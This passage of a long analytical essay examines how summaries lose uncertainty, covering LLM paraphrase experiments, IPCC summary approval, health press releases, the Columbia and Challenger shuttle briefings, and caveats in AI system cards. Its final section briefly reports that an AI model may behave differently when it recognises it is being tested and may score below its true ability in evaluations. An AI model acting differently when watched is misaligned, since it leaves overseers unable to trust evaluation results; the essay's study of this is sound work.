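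Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer answers that sound decisive. Belem and colleagues cite research by Zhou and others in which this kind of training biased models toward expressions of certainty when answering questions. Peters and Chin-Yee propose a similar explanation for the broad claims in the summaries they studied. The explanation is plausible but unproven. The natural test would be to compare rewrites by the same model before and after such training, which nobody in these studies did.

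### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what to preserve. Belem and colleagues added three instructions one after another: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and keep the certainty of the original. With all three, the certainty changed in 40% of scientific paraphrases, down from 51%, and in 42% of news rewrites, down from 64%.

The instruction about certainty mostly corrected the tendency to overstate certainty. Without any of the instructions, 27% of the paraphrases sounded more certain than the source and 24% sounded less certain. With all three, the figures were 19% and 21%. An executive who reads a hundred such findings will no longer be too confident on average, but will still be misled about many of them, so the balance helps little when a decision depends on a single finding.

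Instructions also helped only partly with the clinical documents. Du and colleagues told the models to use only the source, add no diagnoses, and not turn uncertain statements into definite ones. Of the conditions that summaries for clinicians retained, the share stated with the original level of certainty rose from 43–46% to 56–63%. The share rose less in summaries for patients, who are least able to check the evidence themselves, from 34–39% to 43–48%.

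A general request for accuracy can make summaries worse. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. They speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may encourage it, much as people told not to think of an elephant tend to think of one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and did slightly better with the request. The instructions that helped in the other experiments said to preserve the level of certainty, while this one didn't specify what counted as inaccurate.

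The evidence is contradictory on whether lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, keeps its output faithful to the source. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero temperature. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate texts into another language and back, up to 100 times, and report that controlling the temperature and restricting the instructions reduced the drift in facts. Yet Belem and colleagues saw more changes in certainty at zero temperature. The three experiments measured different things, and a setting that makes a model stick to the facts may also make it choose the most common phrasing, which could well be unhedged. Setting the temperature to zero may therefore fail to protect caveats, so the result needs testing.

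Larger models did not reliably preserve certainty better than smaller ones. When Belem and colleagues had the Claude models rewrite findings as news, the certainty changed in 75% of cases for the small Haiku 4.5, 67% for Sonnet 4.6 and 56% for the large Opus 4.7. The GPT-5.4 family showed no such trend, with 44% for the smallest model, 40% for the middle one and 46% for the largest. Unusually, the full-size GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty more often than it raised it (31% of news rewrites against 15%). The judge belongs to the same family and might have favoured it, but one of the older scoring programs ranked the three GPT models in the same order. For paraphrases of X-ray sentences, the larger Gemini model changed the certainty less often than the smaller one (19% against 24%), but the Claude models hardly differed, and the middle GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest. The largest models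 tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the results may not apply to later models.

Training models to preserve uncertainty could work better than instructing them to. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to report their own uncertainty more faithfully, but preserving the uncertainty in someone else's text is a different task. Belem and colleagues suggest training on rewrites that preserve the source's level of certainty, or having a second model compare each rewrite with its source and reject those that change that level, but they have not tested either idea. The second model would have to judge the certainty of single sentences. On that task, GPT-5.4 mini's judgments were only moderately close to the average reader's, and readers often disagreed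 with each other.

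## Comparisons of published reports with their official summaries

Many organizations publish a long technical report together with an official summary. Comparing the two shows how organizations summarize when no experimenter is choosing the text, the length or who does the shortening. The summary writers usually know the subject, have months to do the work, and expect critics to check it.

As in the experiments with language models, a researcher can pair each claim in a summary with its source passage and score how the claim changed. With hundreds of pairs, the researcher can see whether claims tend to change in one direction.

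Pairing each finding in a summary with its source in the report can't detect findings that the summary leaves out. If a summary copies the firm findings word for word and drops most of the hedged ones, every pair gets a perfect score. Counting the confidence terms in each document would reveal the loss, but it would miss a summary that strengthened one claim and weakened another.

The IPCC is the best-documented case for both methods. Each of its working groups publishes detailed chapters, a technical summary and a summary for policymakers, and all three documents now use the same scales of likelihood and confidence. Readers often misunderstand those scales, but a researcher can search for the terms, which the fifth assessment prints in italics. IPCC authors are supposed to keep a "traceable account" that links each statement of uncertainty in the summary to the chapter that supports it.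 But in the first assessment, in 1990, only the physical scientists used uncertainty language, and the IPCC did not try to standardize it until the third, in 2001.

### Which terms reach the summary

Uncertainty terms became more frequent in the IPCC's summaries for policymakers between 2007 and 2019. The summaries in the fourth assessment, in 2007, averaged 4.3 terms per page, while those for two special reports in 2019 averaged 11.0 (land) and 10.8 (oceans and ice). *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, describes two studies of this increase. Mach and three co-authors (2017) compared the fourth and fifth assessments, and Janzwood (2020) extended the count to later special reports.

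Statements of low certainty became rarer in the summaries between the fourth and fifth assessments, although the total number of certainty terms grew. Janzwood also counted these terms in the body of the chapters and found that authors chose them differently there than in the summaries.

The decline in low-certainty statements could have happened without anyone upgrading a weak finding. In its guidance, the IPCC tells authors to reserve low and very low confidence for areas of major concern, and recommends that key findings have strong evidence and fairly high confidence or likelihood. Authors who follow this advice will make the field look more settled than it does in the chapters, even though each sentence in their summary is accurate. Better science would also reduce the number of weak findings, and a count of statements can't distinguish between the two causes.

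Leaving out weak findings is reasonable when they could not change a decision, but some could. The 2007 assessment excluded rapid changes in the flow of the polar ice sheets because they were too poorly understood, and it noted the exclusion. *Uncertainty* points out that a levee built for the middle of the projected range of sea-level rise is very different from one built for the high end. The note about the exclusion may matter more than the range itself to whoever commissions the levee.

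In at least one report, the language of the summary was about as cautious as that of the chapters. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the physical science report of the IPCC's fifth assessment. They ranked the confidence terms from 1 for "very low" to 5 for "very high", and the likelihood terms from 1 to 6. In the summary for policymakers, confidence terms averaged 3.3 and likelihood terms 3.5. In the technical summary and the chapters, the averages were between 3.1 and 3.5. These similar averages rule out a large overall shift towards certainty, but they don't prove that each claim kept its original term, because the documents contain different selections of findings.

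In *The Evolution of Communicating the Uncertainty of Climate Change to Policymakers*, Molina and Abadal (2021) classified the statements in four successive IPCC summaries and found that the share with high or very high certainty rose from 32.8% in the second assessment to 70.2% in the fifth. They compared the summaries only with one another, not with the underlying reports, so two decades of research could account for much of the rise.

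Molina and Abadal's classification is also debatable. They count "likely" and even "more likely than not", which the IPCC defines as any chance above 50%, as high certainty. They put "exceptionally unlikely" in the lowest class, although an author who uses it is almost sure that the event won't happen. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues treat "very unlikely" as no less certain than "very likely", which makes more sense. They also regard "likely" as a middling term, and they call the IPCC's tone "remarkably conservative" partly because the term is so common. A summary that often uses "likely" would therefore look confident in the first study and cautious in the second.

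### A hundred thousand pairs

The largest comparison of paired claims is *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, May 2026), which used language models to score about 114,000 pairs from all six IPCC assessments between 1990 and 2023. Some pairs matched a claim in a summary for policymakers with its source in the technical summary. Others matched a claim in one of ten American and British news outlets with its source in the summary for policymakers.

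At both steps, claims moved towards the more severe end of the source but stayed within the ranges that the IPCC accepts. Most of the shift came from emphasizing the larger values in a reported range. Dropping uncertainty terms contributed less, and choosing worst-case emissions scenarios contributed almost nothing. Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets showed similar patterns.

The sixth assessment projects that sea level will rise by between 0.28 and 1.01 metres by 2100, depending on emissions. A journalist who writes "up to a metre" states nothing false and keeps some hedging, but readers will picture a metre and can't tell that the projected range starts at less than a third of that. Similarly, whoever wrote "Hijacks down by two-thirds" on the slide chose the better of two correct results. Both writers left a false impression without deleting a "likely", so an organization that checks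 its summaries only for missing probability words would approve both.

Pielke, who has long criticized the IPCC for relying on extreme scenarios, welcomed the paper and gives more detail on its scoring in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* He says three models (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rated each shift in severity from −2 to +2. The average shift from the technical summary to the summary for policymakers was between 4% and 13% of the maximum, depending on the assessment, and was largest in 2007. News coverage added another 5 to 9%.

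These are small shifts. On a scale with a maximum of +2, an average shift of 13% is 0.26 of a point. If no claim moved down or rose by more than one step, that would mean about one claim in four rose, and an average of 4% would mean about one in twelve. More claims could have moved, since increases and decreases cancel out in an average.

A slightly biased judge could also produce small average shifts. The three models agreed on the direction, but Gemini gave systematically lower scores than the other two, so the size of the effect depends partly on which model is used. Using a hundred thousand pairs nearly eliminates chance error but doesn't reduce a bias that the models share. For example, if all three rate vivid newspaper prose as more severe than a technical sentence with the same number, every outlet will seem to exaggerate. Researchers could check for this by giving the models pairs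 in which only the style changes and the number stays the same, and pairs that people have shifted by a known amount.

Scoring is more reliable for some changes than for others. A program can check whether a sentence still contains "very likely" without understanding climate science. It is harder to judge whether a sentence emphasizes the upper end of a range, and the main result came from that judgement.

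The categories also overlap. Pielke objects that the upper end of a range such as 0.28 to 1.01 metres depends on high emissions, so a writer who emphasizes it has implicitly chosen a severe scenario. Counting this as a shift in magnitude could make the effect of scenarios look negligible when it isn't. The objection is a good one, and it also means that readers should not treat the range as a forecast with error bars, because it covers different assumptions about what people will do.

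It is also unclear how much of the shift is distortion. IPCC guidance for the fifth assessment encouraged authors to describe the extremes of a range where they matter for managing risk, and a planner may need the worst plausible case more than the middle one. A summary that leads with the upper value can serve that planner well if it also gives the lower value.

### Too severe and too cautious

Pielke argues that if summaries lean towards the severe end, IPCC language can't also be too cautious. He says the new results refute earlier claims that climate scientists understate their findings for fear of seeming alarmist.

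Galiani and colleagues compared each document with the one before it, not with the state of the climate, so their results can't show whether a summary exaggerates the danger. Suppose the best evidence pointed to a sea-level rise of 40 to 100 centimetres, the technical summary cautiously gave 30 to 80, and the summary for policymakers stressed the 80. A scorer would correctly record a shift towards the severe end, even though 80 would still be well below the worst case that the evidence allowed.

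How severe a claim is and how certain it is are separate. "Sea level could possibly rise by a metre" is severe but tentative, while "sea level will rise by at least 20 centimetres" is mild but firm. An IPCC summary could therefore emphasize large values and still use weaker probability words than the evidence would justify.

But Herrando-Pérez and colleagues have not shown that the words are too weak. They contrast the many middling terms with the overwhelming scientific consensus that people are changing the climate. That consensus concerns one broad claim, whereas the terms they counted qualify many findings, including projections for individual regions that nobody could make with much confidence. An honest report on a difficult subject would use "medium confidence" often. Comparing old projections with what happened later is a better test of excessive caution. Molina and Abadal report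 that IPCC projections of carbon dioxide and temperature have been highly accurate, but that its projections of sea-level rise were too low.

### Approval line by line

IPCC summaries get longer in their final stages, so shortening cannot explain every change made to them. Scientists send a draft to member governments for written comments, revise it, and then go through the new version with government delegates sentence by sentence until everyone agrees. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, measured all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments and found that they grew by 17 to 53% between the draft sent for comment and the approved text. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518.

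Mach and colleagues also classified the purposes of 886 revisions to one summary, on the impacts of climate change. Two-thirds of the revisions came from the scientists before the meeting, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. Only about 5% of the purposes concerned how strongly to qualify a claim, compared with 6% for revisions made at the meeting. The figures don't show whether those changes made claims stronger or weaker. The classification relied on the researchers' knowledge of the process, and one of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group that produced the summary. Gabriel Chan, who had worked on another of the summaries, told Inside Climate News (*Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*) that the study left out an important question, how well the final summaries represent the full reports.

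Delegates argue for both weaker and stronger statements of certainty. *Uncertainty* describes the approval of the sixth assessment's physical-science summary in 2021, at which Saudi Arabia repeatedly challenged wording that was not on the official scales. It objected to a statement that human influence had "unequivocally" warmed the climate system. A co-chair replied that this was a fact, and the scientists agreed. The delegates compromised by keeping the word but changing the scope of the claim to "atmosphere, ocean, and land". Germany, by contrast, asked why the summary called it only "virtually certain", rather than a fact, that land would go on warming more than the ocean surface. The scientists explained that natural variability could be large in the near term.

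Interventions like Saudi Arabia's may partly explain why uncertainty terms have multiplied. *Uncertainty* suggests that authors add them in response to governments' requests for clarification, or in anticipation of such requests. If so, some of the hedges in an IPCC summary reflect what a delegate might challenge rather than how weak the evidence is. Legal review may also add hedges to a company's summary, so that an executive learns less from each one.

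Reviewers can also remove material when they disagree about it. In 2014, delegates reviewing the summary on reducing emissions worked through the night without agreeing on the section about international cooperation, and cut it from 677 words to 233. They also dropped three figures and ten panels that showed emissions by region or income group. The final summary gives no sign that the omitted findings were weaker than those that remained, and they may well not have been.

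Other contested findings stay in the summaries. According to *Changing climate change*, large developing countries including China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative carbon emissions in the 2013 physical-science summary. The topic stayed in, though it was reportedly the last part of the text to be approved. The scientists had heard in advance that some governments would object and had prepared.

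During line-by-line approval, the scientists are in the room while others change their sentences, and every approved sentence must be consistent with the full report. Few analysts in a company have this protection. In the hijacking example, nobody asked the analyst whether "suggest" could become "reduces". The IPCC's results may therefore understate how much certainty inflation occurs in ordinary briefings, where the person who produced the evidence seldom sees the final version.

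### Press releases and the news

Most research reaches the public through a press release. The researchers' institution issues this summary, usually with their approval, and journalists then summarize it again. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 health-related press releases from 20 British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

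| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about causes | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggerations, but most of those in the news were already in the press release. If releases with and without exaggerated advice received similar coverage, then 23% of all stories exaggerated advice after a release that had done so (0.40 × 0.58), and 10% did so after one that had not (0.60 × 0.17). About seven in ten stories with exaggerated advice would therefore have followed a release that also exaggerated it. The proportion is about the same for claims about causes, and higher for animal research. An executive tracing a firm-sounding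 claim should therefore start with the earliest summary, which the experts themselves may have approved.

Sumner and colleagues found that exaggerated press releases did not get noticeably more coverage than others. This gives little support to press officers who might defend exaggeration by arguing that journalists ignore cautious releases.

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016) examined caveats in 996 press releases, including releases from scientific journals, and 1,250 news stories. Releases with caveats were no less likely to lead to news coverage than those without. When a release contained a caveat, the odds that the news story had one were more than nine times as high as when it did not.

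Both studies are observational. Press officers may add caveats mainly to releases about important studies, which journalists would cover anyway, and this could hide a reduction in coverage caused by the caveats. Careful journalists may also be drawn to careful releases. Most caveats may still have been lost despite the high odds ratio. If 2% of stories had a caveat when the release lacked one, odds nine times as high would mean only about 16% when the release had one.

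## The Columbia briefing and the case against slides

Organizations seldom publish the briefings behind their decisions, but an accident investigation can make them public. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers spent the next week estimating the damage, and managers concluded that it did not endanger the crew. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through a hole in its front edge. The shuttle broke apart, and all seven astronauts died.

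The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces emails, log entries, a slide from the engineers' briefing and a transcript of the meeting where managers heard the results, so a reader can follow one finding from the engineers to the managers. Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information, argued that the slide obscured the danger, and the slide became a famous example in arguments against briefing executives with slides.

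### From the foam strike to the managers

Ground cameras recorded the strike but did not show the impact clearly. A NASA case study (2011) estimates that the foam was 21 to 27 inches long and hit around panels 5 to 9 of the wing's front edge. Those panels are made of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite, while tiles protect most of the wing's underside.

Over the weekend of 18 and 19 January, analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, ran a program called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. It predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had predicted too much damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's dense, stronger lower layer. But the pieces in those tests were at most 3 cubic inches, while the larger of the analysts' two estimates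 put the debris that hit Columbia at 1,920 cubic inches (20 by 16 by 6 inches).

For the front edge, the analysts used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It indicated that debris hitting at more than 15 degrees would go through a panel, and one of their calculated paths hit a panel at 21 degrees. Since foam is less dense than ice, they judged that it would not go through even at that angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this judgement, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

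The engineers presented their work in a 40-minute briefing at 7:00 a.m. on 24 January. An hour later Don McCormack, who had heard the briefing, summarized it aloud for the mission management team without the engineers' slides. The managers spent about three minutes on the subject.

| Step | What it contained | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' briefing, 7:00 | Five damage scenarios, none showing a threat to the flight; great uncertainty about where the foam hit; foam about 640 times the volume of the test pieces | The request for photographs of the wing; much of the uncertainty about the front edge |
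| McCormack's summary, 8:00 | Possibly significant tile damage, but no sign of a burn-through; one case unfinished; "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, angle and point of impact | That the foam was far larger than anything in the tests |
| Restatement by the chair, Linda Ham | No burn-through, so only a repair after landing | All the uncertainty |
| Engineering log, 8:59 | "There appears to be no safety of flight issue" | The reasons and the unfinished case |
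| Official minutes | Nothing about the foam | The whole subject |

McCormack told the managers that the thermal analysis "does not indicate that there is potential for a burn-through". Ham restated this as "No burn through", which turned the result of a calculation into a claim about the wing. If the calculation was unreliable, her claim could be false even though his statement was true. He agreed with her, adding that the engineers saw no threat "yet in anything that we've looked at". She replied that there was "no issue for this mission", dropping both the "yet" and the limit to what the engineers had looked at. Ham did ask what he meant by significant tile damage, and he described losing an entire tile.

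McCormack did pass on some uncertainty, but all of it concerned the impact. A manager could reasonably have thought the engineers had dealt with this by trying several sizes and locations and finding each one safe. The uncertainty about Crater was more serious because every scenario relied on that program. If it didn't work for large pieces of foam, all five results could be wrong.

### Eleven lines

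The slide that Tufte analysed has eleven lines, including the title. The table gives them in order, mostly in plainer words.

| Line | Content | Effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (title) | "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" | Reassuring |
| 2 | The team reviewed the foam tests used to create Crater, and some other test data | Neutral |
| 3 | Crater "significantly" overpredicted how far foam gets through a tile's coating | Reassuring |
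| 4 | Getting through depends on the foam's speed at right angles to the tile | Neutral |
| 5 | The speed needed varies with volume and mass, e.g. 200 feet per second for 3 cubic inches | Neutral |
| 6 | Soft foam needs "significant" energy to get through the hard coating | Reassuring |
| 7 | The tests show that "it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity" | Worrying |
| 8 | Once through, foam can cause "significant" damage | Worrying |
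| 9 | Small variations in energy above that level can cause "significant" tile damage | Worrying |
| 10 | "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database" | Worrying |
| 11 | The foam ramp has a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the tests | Worrying |

Engineers call a prediction conservative if it errs towards too much damage. Crater was conservative for small pieces, but nobody knew whether it was for large ones, and the title doesn't mention this limit. It also doesn't make clear that "conservatism" describes the model and not the danger to the shuttle. Tufte suggested replacing "Conservatism" with "Irrelevance of Two Models".

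Tufte also criticized the nesting. By the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's count, the slide has six levels of hierarchy for eleven simple sentences, and the key comparison comes at the bottom. Order probably mattered more than indentation, because line 10 has the same indent as line 3. Anyone who stopped after line 6 would have read nothing worrying, although every later line is a warning. The slide doesn't give the ratio of 640, so readers had to divide 1,920 by 3 to get it.

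"Significant" and "significantly" appear five times on the slide. Tufte pointed out that their meanings range from a detectable effect in a largely irrelevant test to enough damage to kill everyone on board. In line 10, "significantly" stands for a 640-fold difference. A hurried reader could easily miss that "it" in line 7 refers to damage to the tiles.

His complaint about units is weaker. The slide writes cubic inches in three styles ("3cu. In", "1920cu in" and "3 cu in"), which is careless, but the units are all there and there is no evidence that anyone misread them.

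A missing comparison seems more serious than the untidy units. Line 5 appears to give the speed at which a 3-cubic-inch piece breaks the coating, but the slide doesn't give the speed of the foam that hit Columbia. The analysts had put it at about 750 feet per second, at an angle of less than 20 degrees. At 20 degrees, the speed at right angles to the tile is

750 × sin 20° = 257 feet per second,

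which is above the 200 needed. At 15 degrees it is 194, just below. So even a piece the size of those in the tests could have broken the coating at the steeper angles, and this one was hundreds of times larger.

The board printed Tufte's analysis and largely endorsed it. It wrote that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realizing that it addressed a threat to life. The board had often received slides from NASA in place of technical reports, and it called the "endemic" use of slides an illustration of NASA's problematic methods of technical communication.

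### Who knew about the caveat

A clearer slide might not have saved the crew, because the engineers also explained their caveats aloud. At the 7:00 briefing they stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far outside the range in which it had been tested. The managers then met without the slides. Tufte notes that the slides also circulated as email attachments, so some managers may have read them, but the transcript shows Ham responding to what McCormack said.

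The format could still have influenced McCormack. In *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, a discussion on his website, Tufte (2003) quotes a later passage about McCormack from the board's report. According to the board, McCormack took the analysis to be rigorous and quantitative, although the engineers had reported it as incomplete and uncertain, and the slide's layout highlighted what management already believed. The board also writes that the uncertainties dropped out when he condensed the briefing into an informal spoken summary, which places most of the loss after the slide.

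The slide was also about tiles, but the fatal hole was in the front edge of the wing. In his printed note on line 7, Tufte wrongly says that tile damage destroyed Columbia. The most important caveat was that the extrapolation from ice to foam was untested. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the engineers never fully presented this caveat to McCormack's group or to the managers, so rewriting the slide could not have restored it.

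But a clear warning about the tiles might have helped indirectly. Managers who understood that the engineers couldn't predict the damage would have had a better reason to photograph the wing, and a photograph might have shown the hole.

### The photographs

NASA engineers and managers made three separate requests for images of Columbia in orbit, which the military could have tried to take. On 22 January NASA asked the Defense Department to prepare to take them, then cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Ham had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and none knew of one. She did not ask the engineers analysing the strike, all of whom wanted images.

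A manager at another contractor told one of the team's leaders that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". The engineers could not show such a need, because they needed the images to find out how bad the damage was. They considered adding a slide about the request to their presentation but dropped the idea. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team, wrote an email warning of "potentially grave hazards" but never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads. The engineers thus withheld their clearest statement of doubt before anyone had summarized their work.

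On 27 January a manager asked Rocha and several other engineers whether they agreed that there was no threat to the flight. They all did, but they also knew that most of the engineers involved still wanted photographs. They accepted the conclusion but thought the evidence for it was poor. The manager had asked only about the conclusion, and so could not tell from their agreement how strong they thought the evidence was.

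On 21 January, Ham gave the management team another reason for not pursuing the matter, saying that any damage didn't matter during the flight because there was "not much we can do about it". But the board describes a rescue or repair that might have brought the crew home, so the uncertainty could have affected decisions during the flight. Leaving it out would have been reasonable if nothing could have been done, but managers had not studied the options and so could not judge which caveats mattered.

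The managers had also largely made up their minds before they heard the analysis. On 17 January, the day after launch and before any analysis had begun, a log entry recorded "low concern" among senior managers. Late on 23 January, a flight director emailed Columbia's commander and pilot that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". The engineers presented their findings less than eight hours later. Because managers had reached their conclusion without the engineers' caveats, the caveats could not have been lost from it.

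### How foam became a maintenance problem

NASA's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew. Yet foam came off on at least 65 of the 79 missions with photographs of the tank, and the shuttles kept landing safely. Engineers and managers gradually came to see foam damage as something to repair between flights.

NASA distinguished an "accepted risk", a known threat that managers had decided to tolerate, from a problem that was "not a safety-of-flight issue", which posed no threat to the crew or vehicle. The board found that people had come to confuse the two. Treating an accepted risk as harmless is certainty inflation. Here it developed over two decades of repeated reviews and did not require anyone to shorten a report.

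In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam came off the same part of another shuttle's tank and damaged a booster rocket. At the next flight review, a manager presented slides arguing that it was safe to continue. Two of the reasons falsely stated that the design had not changed. NASA's safety office added an estimate of a 99% chance that no foam would come off that area. The estimate left out three known losses and included the right-hand side, where none had occurred. After the accident, the board counted seven losses in 72 flights with usable images, or about 10%. A clearer layout would not have corrected any of these errors.

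During Columbia's flight, Ham looked at those slides again and told her boss in an email that the reasoning "was lousy then and still is". Much of her concern was that the foam might delay the next launch. NASA was trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to it. Employees told the board they felt pressure to meet the date.

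An earlier study could have shown managers why the location of the damage mattered. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that tile failure would destroy a shuttle on about one mission in 1,000, with debris responsible for about 40% of that risk. They attributed 85% of the risk to 15% of the tiled area, which makes that part about 32 times as dangerous per square foot as the rest. NASA praised the study but, in the board's view, never made full use of it.

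The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave the slide one page in its chapter on organizational causes and blamed many other failings. Shuttle managers had relied on past success instead of testing, and years of budget cuts had left safety staff without enough money or independence to challenge them. Boeing had just moved responsibility for Crater to a new office, where the engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before. The management team met five times during the 16-day flight, though the rules called for daily meetings. Managers made engineers prove that the shuttle was in danger when they should have demanded proof that it was safe. The board wrote in its synopsis, which Spaceflight Now published, that management practices were "as much a cause" of the accident as the foam.

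### Challenger

Tufte had made a similar argument about the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against flying in cold weather because the cold might stop the rubber seals from working. Managers went ahead, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after take-off. Tufte argued that the engineers' charts did not show how damage to the seals depended on temperature, and he drew a graph to show the relationship.

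*Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger* (2002) defends the engineers, arguing that Tufte never established what they knew or believed at the time, or what they could and should have known. This is a serious objection, because a graph drawn years later may use data that the engineers did not have or did not know was relevant. According to Vice, one critic also found Tufte's graph inaccurate.

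In the Challenger case, managers heard the engineers' recommendation and overruled it. Columbia's engineers endorsed the reassuring conclusion but had trouble conveying how little evidence supported it. Clearer charts might have made the Thiokol engineers' case more persuasive, but they would not have given Columbia's engineers the missing tests or photographs.

Engineers and managers at NASA also disagreed about the overall risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated Challenger, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose one. Columbia was the second shuttle lost in 113 flights.

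A thousandfold difference is far too large to be explained by how people interpret words such as "unlikely". Feynman estimated the chance of failure as "of the order of a percent" and added that it was hard to be more accurate. In his account, managers took each safe flight with damaged seals as evidence of safety, although the design did not allow for any damage. The board later found similar reasoning about foam.

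Feynman also complained about briefings full of "bullets", little black circles in front of phrases that were supposed to summarize things. Tufte cites this complaint in his case against PowerPoint, but PowerPoint did not go on sale until 1987. NASA's habit of briefing in fragments was older than the software, so dropping the software would not necessarily end the habit.

### Testing slides against prose

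On his website, Tufte goes beyond this one slide and calls PowerPoint itself "inherently defective". Several readers disagreed. Karl Keller pointed out that an unclear "it" would be just as unclear in a typed report. David Glover, an advertising writer, rewrote the slide as a few short bullet points. He wrote that the tests had used small pieces of foam, that the piece that hit Columbia was 10 to 20 times larger, and that "We don't know how much damage this could cause." His size estimate is far too low for volume, though about right for length, but his version shows that the main caveat can fit on a slide in nine words.

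Tufte replied that nearly all the PowerPoint presentations he had studied were poor, so either the program was at fault or nearly all its users were stupid. A third explanation is that people tend to use slides when they have little time and their audience wants a conclusion, and those conditions encourage them to leave out caveats in any format. People who write technical reports have more time and space, and their readers want the details. Comparing slides with reports therefore can't isolate the effect of the format.

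When another reader, Mark Reilly, asked for scientific evidence, Tufte agreed that testing PowerPoint like a new drug was an interesting idea. He cited no trial but called the board's experience "a fairly clean test". He later added that a second group of experts, which reviewed NASA's return to flight in 2005, had reached the same conclusion as the board, that PowerPoint is an inappropriate tool for engineering reports. The board itself was more cautious, calling the use of slides instead of technical papers an illustration of a problem.

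Neither expert group compared slides with prose under equal conditions, though their experience still deserves weight, and they had good reason to want full reports because they were reconstructing technical decisions. In a proper test, the same engineers would present the same finding in both forms, at the same length, to managers chosen at random. The managers would then be asked what had not been tested and whether they would request photographs. If the prose version were longer, the experiment would partly measure the effect of summarizing.

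One accident can't show how much slides contribute to bad decisions. If nine in ten NASA briefings used slides as muddled as this one, investigators would probably find such a slide before an accident even if slides did no harm. To judge the effect of slides, they would need to know how often the briefings for safe missions were just as bad, but few people examine those. Nobody can test whether a better slide would have changed what happened in January 2003.

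Columbia is still good evidence that including a caveat in a document is not enough to inform its readers, though people often assume it is. The two volumes were on the slide, and the engineers had explained the problem aloud to the man who briefed the managers an hour later.

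## AI evaluation caveats in model documentation and leadership decisions

AI companies keep most of the briefings behind a model's release private, so outsiders seldom have records like those from the Columbia investigation. But the companies publish system cards, which often run to hundreds of pages and open with a short summary, and even shorter launch announcements. Outside testers also publish results. Readers can therefore check whether a caveat in the full text of an evaluation also appears in its public summaries, but they usually can't check whether leaders heard it before deciding.

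### What is uncertain in an AI evaluation

Every rate that evaluators measure has sampling error, but an AI evaluation can also mislead in ways that more trials would not fix.

A model can score below its true ability because of poor instructions, missing tools or lack of time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for capability tests, and used five tasks, before the AI company Anthropic released the model in September 2026. Testers with more time might get more out of the model, so a result like this is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what the model can do.

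The test may also measure something other than the risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the campaign's targets were simulated people, and the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models, so the *System Card* classifies the result as inconclusive.

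A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. More tests can't settle this, because the model may recognize those too.

Finally, somebody has to decide what a score means. Developers define thresholds that describe dangerous abilities calling for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 covers one that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. No test score directly shows whether a model could replace a rare expert. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but asked what higher number would have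 changed the decision.

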